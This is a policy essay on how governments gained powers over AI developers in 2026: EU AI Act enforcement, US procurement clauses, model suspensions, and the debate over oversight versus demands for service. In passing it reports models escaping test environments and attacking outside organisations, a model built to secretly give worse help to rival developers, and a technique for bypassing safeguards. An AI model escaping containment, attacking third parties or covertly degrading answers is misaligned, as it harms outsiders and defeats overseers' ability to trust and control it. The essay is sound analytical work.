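While Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court, governments gained new powers over AI companies as regulators and as customers. The European Commission became able to investigate and fine frontier developers. The agency that does much of the US government's civilian buying drafted its own version of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, then backed away from it.

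### The European Commission starts to enforce the AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate a developer's breach of the AI Act, order a correction and impose a fine, according to Soares in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company has its headquarters.

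The AI Office intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It keeps formal powers, such as orders and fines, for cases where talking is not enough. If a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

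Settlements of this kind let a company design its own remedy. They also let officials obtain changes without proving a breach, and a company that fears a large fine may volunteer for more than the Act requires. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, and a fine of 3 percent of a full year's revenue at that rate would be $1.41 billion. That is about 14 times the most that the Pentagon's agreement could have paid the company in a year, and not far below the $2 billion or more that Anthropic said it might lose through exclusion. An official who wanted to misuse the AI Act could threaten a company with a fine of that size, so the procedural safeguards are very important.

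The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

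In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents about the incidents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

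Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made these inquiries public in October. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

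The Act may not cover the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to both incidents because the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The lawyers' reading is more natural if the models were not yet on sale. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these models to get out. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, its claim to the exemption would be much weaker. The Commission has the better argument about what the law ought to do, since a model that can break into other organisations is dangerous before anyone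 buys it. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide how far that purpose can justify departing from the more natural reading.

The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a news service, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. That is little more than one AI safety employee for each company that received a request, and some of those companies employ thousands of engineers.

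The monitoring of use is the closest of Virkkunen's three subjects to the Anthropic dispute. A developer can describe how customers use its model only if it can find out, and Anthropic had no way to see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. A strict monitoring duty could therefore have conflicted with the secrecy a military customer wants. The AI Act's military exclusion avoids this conflict.

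### A European ban on one use of AI

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. Apps that generate the latter are often called "nudification" apps, because they turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban was part of a package of amendments that otherwise gave companies more time, by postponing most rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

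The EU already had some power over such images. In January it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there and raised concerns about X's AI tool, Grok. But that law covers how platforms handle risks from content, and the new ban covers the system that makes the images.

A company cannot avoid the ban by changing its contracts, and a customer cannot waive it. In that sense, the ban interferes with a product more than the Pentagon's demand did. It is still ordinary regulation, because elected legislators passed it, it applies to every supplier, and most of the people it protects have no contract with the app's maker.

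A legislature could likewise forbid mass surveillance with AI, no matter who supplies the model. Europe has not done this for its armed forces, because the AI Act excludes military systems.

### Enforcement by American states

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

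California's suit against OpenAI concerns a single company, as Hegseth's designation did. Because every enforcement action singles out somebody, this alone does not show that a government is abusing its power. However, California has to persuade a judge that OpenAI did something wrong, and OpenAI can see and answer the allegations before a court makes a final finding. Hegseth, by contrast, made his finding before hearing from Anthropic.

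OpenAI could reasonably object that lawsuits are a haphazard way to regulate. If a judge decides which safeguards were adequate, other developers will probably treat the decision as a standard, although no legislature wrote it and the judge heard about only one incident. California could answer that companies in every other industry face claims over foreseeable harm, and that a developer knows far more than a legislature about how its test environments might fail.

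According to a November summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit on 17 November that will lead enforcement of the state's RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. The act takes effect in January. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, so the state will have specialists in two places. That may help it deal with large developers, and it separates the officials who write rules from the lawyers who have to prove a violation in court.

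### Federal orders about releases and changes to models

In April Anthropic decided on its own to restrict its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. It also offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which, like the other recipients, depended on the company's willingness to share the model.

Two months later the US government intervened much more forcefully. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models and that developers in India lost access overnight. Anthropic's customers abroad had no part in the decision and no time to prepare.

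A government can have good reasons to act that quickly. If a model lets ordinary criminals break into hospitals, they could do a lot of damage during a month of legal argument. But an order that takes effect overnight gives the company and its customers little chance to correct a mistake. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time. That does not show that officials had a bad motive for the suspension, but it would make a prompt review especially useful. Even SB 1047 would have left such an order to a judge.

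Also in June, a presidential memo barred every military vendor from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American troops depend on unless the government approves first. The rule directly addresses the danger Michael described in March, that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation.

The memo makes Hegseth's case for exclusion look weaker. He had found in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and three months later the White House adopted one. The government could reply that a rule against tampering does little to stop a vendor who would tamper in secret, and that Michael also worried about what Anthropic might train into its next model. Both replies are fair, but neither explains why the Pentagon could not have tried this rule, together with its existing tests of new versions, before telling every contractor to remove Claude from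 Pentagon work.

A rule like this also has drawbacks for the military. A vendor that discovers its model gives dangerous medical answers, for example, may have to wait for an official's approval before correcting it. To protect the government's position as a customer, the memo also gives it a say in how developers maintain their models, which is normally a subject for development oversight.

The Pentagon did not return to Anthropic after the memo. In September, its chief technology officer said the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company.

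The House committee's April bill on the Defense Production Act deals only with the government's power to compel companies. It would not stop an agency head from excluding a supplier under the 2018 law as Katsas interpreted it.

### The civilian clause, from "any lawful" use to a narrower licence

The General Services Administration (GSA) issued a draft clause for all AI contracts on 6 March 2026, a week after it suspended Anthropic's models on its platform. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) traces the draft's history.

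GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the vendor. This was essentially the Pentagon's demand, but GSA added a requirement about the product's behaviour. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This would not have required anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

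Suppose a small software company sells a welfare agency a claims-handling tool built on a large developer's model. A year later, an official wants the tool to search claimants' messages for signs of political activity. The agency's lawyers think this is legal, but the developer's usage policy forbids it. Under the March draft, that policy would not have applied. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read the draft as also covering filters and other guardrails that work while the model is answering, so a separate filter that blocked such searches would have had to let them through. If the developer had trained the model itself to refuse, the refusal could have stayed, because removing it would have meant retraining.

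The draft therefore gave developers a reason to train a limit into the model, where it would have survived, instead of writing it openly in a contract, where it would have had no effect. Officials who worry about hidden restrictions should want developers to put limits in the contract.

The draft would also have made the small company responsible for the developer's compliance, although the developer had signed nothing with the government. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that a contractor may have only a click-through agreement with the developer, which it cannot negotiate. The company would have had to promise the agency something only the developer could deliver, or find another model.

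GSA wanted such a clause because a public agency that pays for software does not want it to refuse lawful work, as Claude had refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts in 2025. The draft did allow an agency and a vendor to change the licence for a particular order, so a vendor could have obtained a ban on surveillance if it persuaded the official making the purchase.

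Critics of the GSA's draft clause included groups that often disagree about AI regulation. In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, expressed "grave concerns" and objected to the irrevocable licence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned of less competition and higher costs in its *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026).

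GSA published a very different draft on 17 June and asked for comments again. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and only with the features the vendor sold commercially. In the welfare example, the official would need a new order before searching claimants' messages, and the companies could refuse it. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in its comments (summarised in PSC, 2026).

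The June draft also gave vendors some protection against being penalized without warning. The March version had made a vendor pay for removing its model if an agency ended the contract because the model broke the "unbiased AI principles", which came from Trump's order on "woke AI". The June draft required the agency to first tell the vendor in writing what was wrong, share enough information for the vendor to understand the complaint, and give it a chance to fix the problem.

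Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected in August to the bias principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing regulation made without formal rulemaking first. Officials could use it at once, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA has promised a formal process with another round of comments, but the clause applies in the meantime, and officials may add it to existing contracts.

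*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) details the changes from the June draft and does not list a return to "any lawful" use among them. The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the narrower licence survived, this override matters much less than it would have in March, because a vendor's ban on surveillance does not conflict with a contract to process benefit claims. The ban could still conflict with a contract whose stated purpose is surveillance, but the vendor would know that purpose before signing.

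The bias rules also became milder. A vendor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective. If an agency ends the contract for cause, the most the vendor can owe for removing the model is 25 percent of the value of the affected order. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could use the word "ideological" as an excuse to drop a vendor over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, though much less than before.

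Anex-Ries's assessment seems right. A customer may stop using a product for almost any reason, so the power to suspend is not alarming by itself. It would be more worrying if an official suspended a model for its politics and then urged other agencies to do the same.

GSA's retreat also weakens the idea that every government buyer needs "any lawful use" terms. Some of the work GSA buys for is sensitive, yet after two rounds of comments it decided it could manage with less. The Pentagon can fairly answer that a commander under attack, unlike a welfare office, has no time to negotiate a new order.

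### Who decides and who can object

The table sets the main measures of 2026 beside the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it covers | What a company may refuse | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission | All providers, though each investigation concerns one | Not an information request, but it can propose its own remedy | The EU's Court of Justice |
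| EU ban on nudification apps | EU legislators, then several enforcement bodies | Everyone | Nothing | National or EU courts |
| California's suit against OpenAI | A judge, at the state's request | One company | It can contest every claim | Higher courts |
| June order to suspend two models | The US government | One company | Apparently nothing at the time | A court, after the order takes effect |
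| June memo on military models | The president | All vendors whose models troops depend on | It can decline new contracts, but needs approval to change a model in use | A court, once an agency applies the memo |
| GSA's final clause | GSA, then the official who buys | All vendors that sell language models under its contracts | It can decline to sell | A contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
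| Section 4713 exclusion | The head of an agency | One company | It can refuse the agency's terms, at the risk of exclusion | Only the D.C. Circuit |

An official can make two of these decisions, suspending a model and excluding a supplier, against a single company with immediate effect and without going to a judge first. Suspension is a form of oversight that addresses a product's dangers, while exclusion is a purchasing decision about a supplier's reliability. In either case, the company's customers may leave before it gets a hearing.

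### Whether a European buyer could exclude a vendor for refusing a use term

Constantin argued that the Anthropic dispute could not happen the same way in Europe. Because the AI Act does not cover purely military systems, a European developer that refused a military use would rely on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. This is right about the AI Act, but European governments buy under separate procurement laws, which let governments exclude suppliers and let suppliers challenge an exclusion.

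A European ministry may ask for a model it can use for any lawful purpose, but it must tie its requirements to what it is buying, keep them proportionate and treat bidders equally. If a developer will not accept the term, its bid does not meet the requirements and it loses that contract, without anyone having to call the developer a threat.

Excluding the developer from bidding is harder. For ordinary purchases, the EU's 2014 procurement directive lists the permitted grounds, which include convictions for fraud or corruption, unpaid taxes, grave professional misconduct and serious failures under an earlier public contract. Governments cannot freely add new grounds about a company's professional conduct. Openly refusing to agree to a clause is not on the list, and it is hard to describe as misconduct when the company has broken no promise. A developer that signed a contract for all lawful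 uses and then blocked some of them would be at much greater risk of exclusion if its failure was serious enough for the ministry to end the contract early. Even then, it could try to show that it had put things right, and an exclusion on that ground could last at most three years.

Defence purchases fall under a separate directive of 2009, which lets a ministry exclude a company that it finds, even on the basis of secret sources, too unreliable to rule out risks to national security. The directive's preamble mentions features of the company's products as a possible source of risk. A defence ministry could argue, much as Katsas did, that a developer which objects to military uses might train those objections into its next model. The argument would have a reasonable chance, since "unreliable" is a broader word than "adversary" and does not obviously require bad intentions.

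European law would still limit what the ministry could do with its finding. The exclusion would apply to the contract on offer. The ministry could also reject the developer as a subcontractor on that contract if it applied the same standards and gave its reasons in writing. But the directive gives it no power to tell an aircraft maker what software to use in its civilian business. A rejected bidder can normally challenge the decision before the ministry signs with someone else, because the ministry must wait at least ten days. Anthropic, by contrast, received the Section 4713 determination 16 days after Hegseth put it into effect.

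These protections have large gaps. The defence directive does not apply to contracts for intelligence activities, which would include some of the work Claude did for the Pentagon. The EU's treaties also let a government set aside procurement rules when its essential security interests in arms and military equipment require it. The Court of Justice reads that exception narrowly, and a general-purpose language model is not obviously military equipment, but a version built to select targets might be. Companies from outside the EU have even less protection, because each member state decides whether they can compete for its defence contracts. Mistral, a French developer that builds defence models, would therefore have more legal protection than Anthropic if both refused the same clause.

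## Whether the two kinds of state power differ in principle, as argued since February 2026

European law would give a vendor that refuses a clause more protection than American law gave Anthropic. Neither body of law, however, explains why a government should be able to oversee how a company builds a model but not dictate the terms on which the company sells it, a question people have argued about since February 2026. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained on Twitter that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin (2026) quoted and answered his remark on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

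### Whether oversight arms the state

Wiblin has called for oversight of frontier AI for years, so the complaint was partly about him. He answered that nobody has to be for or against government control in general. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety, and still object if the chief uses that power to demand bribes from drivers.

That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. But a more serious objection to oversight starts from the fact that the fire chief could demand bribes only because the city had given him power over the streets.

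In *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon but called the company naive for wanting more regulation. He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that putting them into law would hand "a fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted to abuse them. Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising the government's tariffs, a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or dangerously autonomous for refusing an order. Patel pointed out that the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and a government willing to stretch those laws would presumably do more with one designed for AI.

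Anthropic does want stronger laws. In June Amodei asked for binding regulation beyond transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Patel also quoted an Anthropic document suggesting that the rules for the most advanced models might come to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance.

Patel's examples do not fit existing laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by casualties and damage, and a model that criticises tariffs causes neither. Hegseth threatened Anthropic when there was no AI regulator, so the lack of one did not protect the company. Patel himself listed other ways a president could harass an AI company, including power-plant permits, antitrust enforcement and the government's contracts with the company's suppliers.

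Patel is more persuasive about licensing. An official who enforces SB 53 has to sue and wait for a judge to rule, while an official who grants licences can do great damage by not responding. Patel also accepted that safety measures are costly and that a company has little reason to adopt them if its rivals don't. His argument is therefore a good reason to prefer some kinds of oversight to others, but a weak reason to reject oversight altogether.

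### Elected officials and the vendor's veto

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Any limit on military use requires someone to interpret it. If a vendor allowed autonomous systems only for defence, for example, someone would have to decide whether an American aircraft carrier is defensive off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Luckey thought such judgments belonged to people whom voters can remove. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, similarly called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

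Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery, quotes Luckey with approval. It then takes up Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that keeps the final say over its models is building a rival to the American military, and no government will tolerate one. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Leicht's *Locked Down* places this argument in a longer history, in which states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology.

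Thompson did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he considered Hegseth's measures extreme. He also thought AI surveillance was a real problem that needed new laws.

Wiblin objected that Thompson had slipped from predicting what powerful governments do to saying what everyone else should accept. A robber with a gun will predictably get the wallet, but that doesn't make it his. Wiblin also doubted that Thompson's theory explained the Pentagon's behaviour. A government that feared private companies with the power of nuclear states would presumably have made rules for the whole industry and would not have offered OpenAI a contract. The theory fitted somewhat better by June, when the government suspended two Anthropic models over what they could do, though it again acted against only one company.

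Wiblin replied to Luckey that citizens of a democracy may decline to work on projects they oppose. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' limits on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll shows that voters and elected officials can disagree, but it does not settle who should decide. Birchtree, a personal blog, made the better point that the Pentagon was not enforcing any law Congress had passed on military AI; Hegseth had written the "any lawful use" policy himself.

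Anthropic's limits could act as a veto only if the Pentagon depended on Claude, and dependence is a problem whatever the vendor's politics. Patel, though angry at the government, said that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused to use Anthropic's models too. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut the military off from Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a war Musk considered unjust, a condition no general could accept. According to Wiblin, though, Anthropic's contract did not let it cut off the military suddenly, and the government had accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI.

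Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose dealing with dependence on vendors through engineering. The military's own software would send each task to one of several models, record which version answered, apply the military's rules and require a person to approve any consequential action. If a vendor changed its policy or withdrew, the military could switch to another model. Wei and Shu did not build or test such a system, and switching can be hard in practice. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites reports that American forces kept using Claude in their strikes on Iran after Trump's order because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

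Thompson later had better evidence for distrusting Anthropic. When the company released its model Fable 5 in June, it said the model would give less effective help to anyone using it to develop rival frontier models, without telling them when it did so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It soon reversed this and said the model would openly pass such requests to an older one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argued that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to alter its models silently to get the policies it wanted, which was what critics had feared from it as a military supplier.

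This is a fair criticism, because a military customer would be right to worry about a vendor that had thought it acceptable to give users worse answers without telling them which ones. Anthropic did disclose the practice, though, which a saboteur would not do, and Hegseth could not have relied in March on something that happened in June.

### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, accepted for the sake of argument that the Pentagon could reasonably ask for "all lawful use". He thought the term was odd because missile contracts don't include one like it. They may not need to, since a buyer who owns a missile can normally use it for anything legal. But the punishment alarmed him. In his interview with EconTalk (2026), Ball summarised the government's message as a threat to try to destroy the company unless it did business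 on the government's terms, which he called a usurpation of private property.

Ball thought even the narrower exclusion, which covers only contractors' work for the Pentagon, could change an industry. He asked whether Microsoft would have become the company it is today if the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Windows in their military work in the early 1990s. He also worried about foreign customers, who can trust an American software company partly because it is separate from the American government, while many assume that a large Chinese technology company serves the Chinese military. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* repeated his observation that the US had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk. That makes it harder to believe that officials were simply ranking suppliers by danger, although they may have had other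 ways to keep Chinese models out of military systems.

Ball and Wiblin make points that support a distinction in principle between the two kinds of state power. Safety rules protect people outside a sale, whereas a demand for better terms benefits the state as a party to it. The authority to impose safety rules therefore doesn't imply the authority to demand better terms.

However, even democracies sometimes compel service. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill military orders before others, and civil rights laws require restaurants to serve customers of every race. Most people accept these laws because they accept the reasons for them. If compelled service is sometimes justified, legitimacy alone cannot distinguish a safety rule from a demand for service.

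Wiblin rightly argued that people may judge what a government decides as well as who decides it. But a defender of the Pentagon can also judge the decision itself and reach the opposite verdict on surveillance. A principle could settle the dispute only if both of them could accept it without knowing who will be in office.

### Leaving the limits to legislatures

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, looked for a principled difference by changing the parties. He imagined a new administration in 2029 that wants to use xAI's model to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law, and a company that refuses. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would dislike this one. Rozenshtein applied the same rule to both cases: the company may refuse, and the president may buy from another company, but neither may force the other to work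 with it.

Under this rule the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not organise what Rozenshtein called a "secondary boycott", in which the government presses other companies to stop dealing with its target. Eight of the ten largest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products, so such pressure could be considerable.

Rozenshtein did not think private bargaining should settle the rules for military AI, however. He pointed out that Anthropic's limits could not restrain the government for long, because it could get a model without them from another supplier. Patel's estimate of the cost of surveillance supports this. At March 2026 prices, using a cheap, freely downloadable model to examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expected prices to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the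 cost to $300 million by 2028. A ban in one company's contract might delay such a system by a year or two, but a statute would apply whichever model the government used.

Rozenshtein thinks Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, also proposes requiring the executive to get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Elected members could then stop a surveillance system before it started, but they would have to learn about sensitive plans, and a deadlocked Congress could delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

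Gilad Abiri, a law professor, reached a similar view by studying Anthropic. In January the company published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have, including a duty to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The document does not cover some specialised models, and Anthropic told a journalist that its military models would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri's main complaint was that publishing rules does not give the public a say in them. Anthropic had tried public input in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a model. Only about half of their principles overlapped with the company's own version. Abiri concluded that whether AI should pick bombing targets must not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

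Congress has not set these limits. Michael and Rozenshtein both appealed to Congress but drew opposite conclusions from the lack of a law. Michael thought a vendor shouldn't forbid a use that Congress had not forbidden. But Congress had not ordered vendors to permit the use either, and a company ordinarily needs nobody's permission to turn down a contract, so until there is a law, it can refuse the clause the Pentagon asks for.

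A legislature can also choose badly. Congress could require every AI company to serve the military without limits, much as Parliament authorised secret orders to Apple. Such a law would be more democratic than Hegseth's memorandum, but it would still compel service. Rozenshtein and Abiri give a good answer on who should set the limits, but legislators still need to distinguish a safety rule from a demand for service, because they have to decide how much of each power to grant.

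### Six ways to draw the line

The debate and the court cases suggest at least six ways to separate the two powers. The table applies them to seven measures.

| Measure | Development or use? | Forbids harm or compels service? | General law or single target? | State as sovereign or buyer? | Declining to buy or punishing? | Reviewable reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Development | Mostly compels disclosure | General | Sovereign | Neither | Yes, before any penalty |
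| 2023 reporting order | Development | Compels disclosure | General | Sovereign | Neither | Yes, under general administrative law |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Use | Forbids harm | General | Sovereign | Neither | Yes |
| "All lawful uses" term | Use | Requests service | General | Buyer | Declining to buy from those who refuse | Few, and a buyer needs few |
| Threat to compel supply | Use, or development if it required retraining | Compels service | Single | Sovereign | Neither, since it forces a sale | Not until there is an order |
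| Ban on contractors' dealings | Neither | Forbids trade | Single | Sovereign, though Hegseth presented it as procurement | Punishing | No |
| Section 4713 exclusion | Use, with fears about future development | Forbids purchases | Single | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, but afterwards |

The distinction between development and use puts the ban on nudification apps in the same category as the Pentagon's demands, although the ban is an ordinary law that protects people from abuse. The distinction also depends on an engineering choice, because a demand to remove a limit on use becomes a demand about development if the developer has trained that limit into the model.

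The distinction between rules that forbid harm and orders that compel service fits the nudification ban and the threat to compel supply well. It fits poorly with SB 53, which requires companies to write reports, and with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, which prohibits conduct without preventing an obvious harm.

A general law is usually safer than an order against one company, because an official can't use it to hurt an enemy without also hurting friends. But the number of companies a measure covers doesn't determine whether it is oversight or pressure over terms. The "all lawful uses" term is pressure even though it applies to every vendor, and California's suit against OpenAI is oversight even though it concerns one company.

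Courts distinguish between the state as sovereign and the state as buyer to decide how much latitude to give officials. That distinction does not separate good uses of sovereign power from bad ones, since SB 53 and the ban on contractors' dealings both count as sovereign acts.

Ball's distinction between declining to buy and punishing is the most useful one for procurement. Daniel Castro drew it before Hegseth acted. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) reports his warning that compulsion or a designation would take the matter beyond contractual negotiation. But the distinction is irrelevant to a regulator who buys nothing, and it is less clear in the Section 4713 case. The Pentagon has a real interest in what its contractors put into the products it buys, so keeping Claude out of those products is partly a purchasing decision, even though Anthropic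 loses other customers as a result.

Reasons that a court can review are a safeguard, but they do not show which kind of power an official is using. The Section 4713 exclusion came with written reasons and the D.C. Circuit reviewed it, but the dispute was about a contract term. A customer can legitimately choose another supplier without explaining much.

Two questions help tell the two kinds of power apart better than any one of these distinctions. The first is whether the government would want the measure even if it never bought anything from the company. The second is what the company would lose by refusing, apart from the government's business.

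California would require safety reports even from a developer that sold it nothing, and the 2023 reporting order and the nudification ban likewise don't depend on government purchases. These measures are oversight, and should be judged by whether they prevent enough harm to justify the burden they impose. The other four measures make sense only because the Pentagon wanted to use a model or keep one out of its supplies. For those, what a vendor loses by refusing matters. A vendor that rejects the "all lawful uses" term loses a customer. Under the threat to compel supply, it would have lost the right to refuse, and under the ban on contractors' dealings, it would have lost customers with no military connection. The Section 4713 exclusion falls between these. It is a purchasing decision to the extent that the Pentagon needs it to keep Claude out of its own systems, but it becomes pressure when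 a narrower measure would have been enough.

In a pandemic, a government may order a company to supply vaccines, which is compelled service for the sake of the public. A measure that fails the first question is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it cannot be justified by analogy to safety rules, and officials should have clear permission from the legislature for it. Both questions are reliable only if officials are honest about what they want. If an official used a real safety power to get better terms for the government, the law would pass both questions, and that result would be misleading about what the official was doing.

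### A licence withheld over a contract

Suppose a law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. A company has a model ready that would earn $8 million a day. It also has a government contract worth $100 million a year, which bans mass surveillance, and the government wants the ban removed. The licensing body writes that the company's application is incomplete. An official then calls to say that the review might move faster if the contract dispute were resolved.

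A 60-day delay would cost the company $480 million, nearly five years of income from the contract, so the company would probably give up the ban within a week. Yet the law as written is general, concerns development, prevents harm and allows an appeal.

The company would have good legal arguments based on the gun group's case and the rule against arbitrary decisions. But it would have to prove what the official said on the phone, and win before the delay cost it more than the contract was worth. Ball described such informal pressure as very hard to sue over.

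A licensing body can have honest reasons to review a government contract. If the contract let an agency use the model for dangerous biology with all monitoring switched off, the body might reasonably withhold approval until the contract restored the monitoring. One way to test whether a demand is honest is to ask whether the body would make it if the customer were a university. A demand for monitoring might well pass that test, but a demand that the customer be free to spy on Americans would not.

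The suspension of two Anthropic models in June came close to licensing. In *The Week Washington Found the Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable*, Saunders called it a licensing regime because Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States, and faced civil penalties for mistakes. In *What Dario Wanted*, pastormiles wrote that the order took effect immediately and without a hearing, three days after the models' release. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone.

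In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws. The concern was probably not invented, because Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had apparently reported the technique. There is no sign that officials wanted a concession on the Pentagon's terms in return for lifting the order. But the lack of detailed reasons made that suspicion hard to dispel, so giving them would have protected the government as well as Anthropic.

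New York's regulator cannot turn away a developer that has filed properly, so the state's register avoids much of this danger but cannot stop a dangerous model. If legislators want a licence that can stop one, they should list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for the decision. They could also require officials to record every contact with the company, so that there is evidence if an official mentions the contract.

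### An agency that both tests and buys

Suppose one agency tests frontier models for the government and also buys them for its own staff. Two companies' models each fail 6 of 300 safety tests. One company has accepted the agency's contract terms, and the agency describes that company's result as within the normal range. The other has refused the terms, and the agency publishes that company's result as a safety concern. Both statements are defensible, but the second company starts to lose private customers.

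The conflict of interest can also make an agency too lenient. Officials who depend on a model have a reason to overlook its failures, especially if replacing it would take months. The risk then falls on outsiders, who never see the contract.

Michael had conflicting roles because he assessed the risk from Anthropic while negotiating with it. Even if his assessment was sincere, he was poorly placed to notice if his annoyance at Anthropic for being difficult in negotiations had turned into a fear of sabotage.

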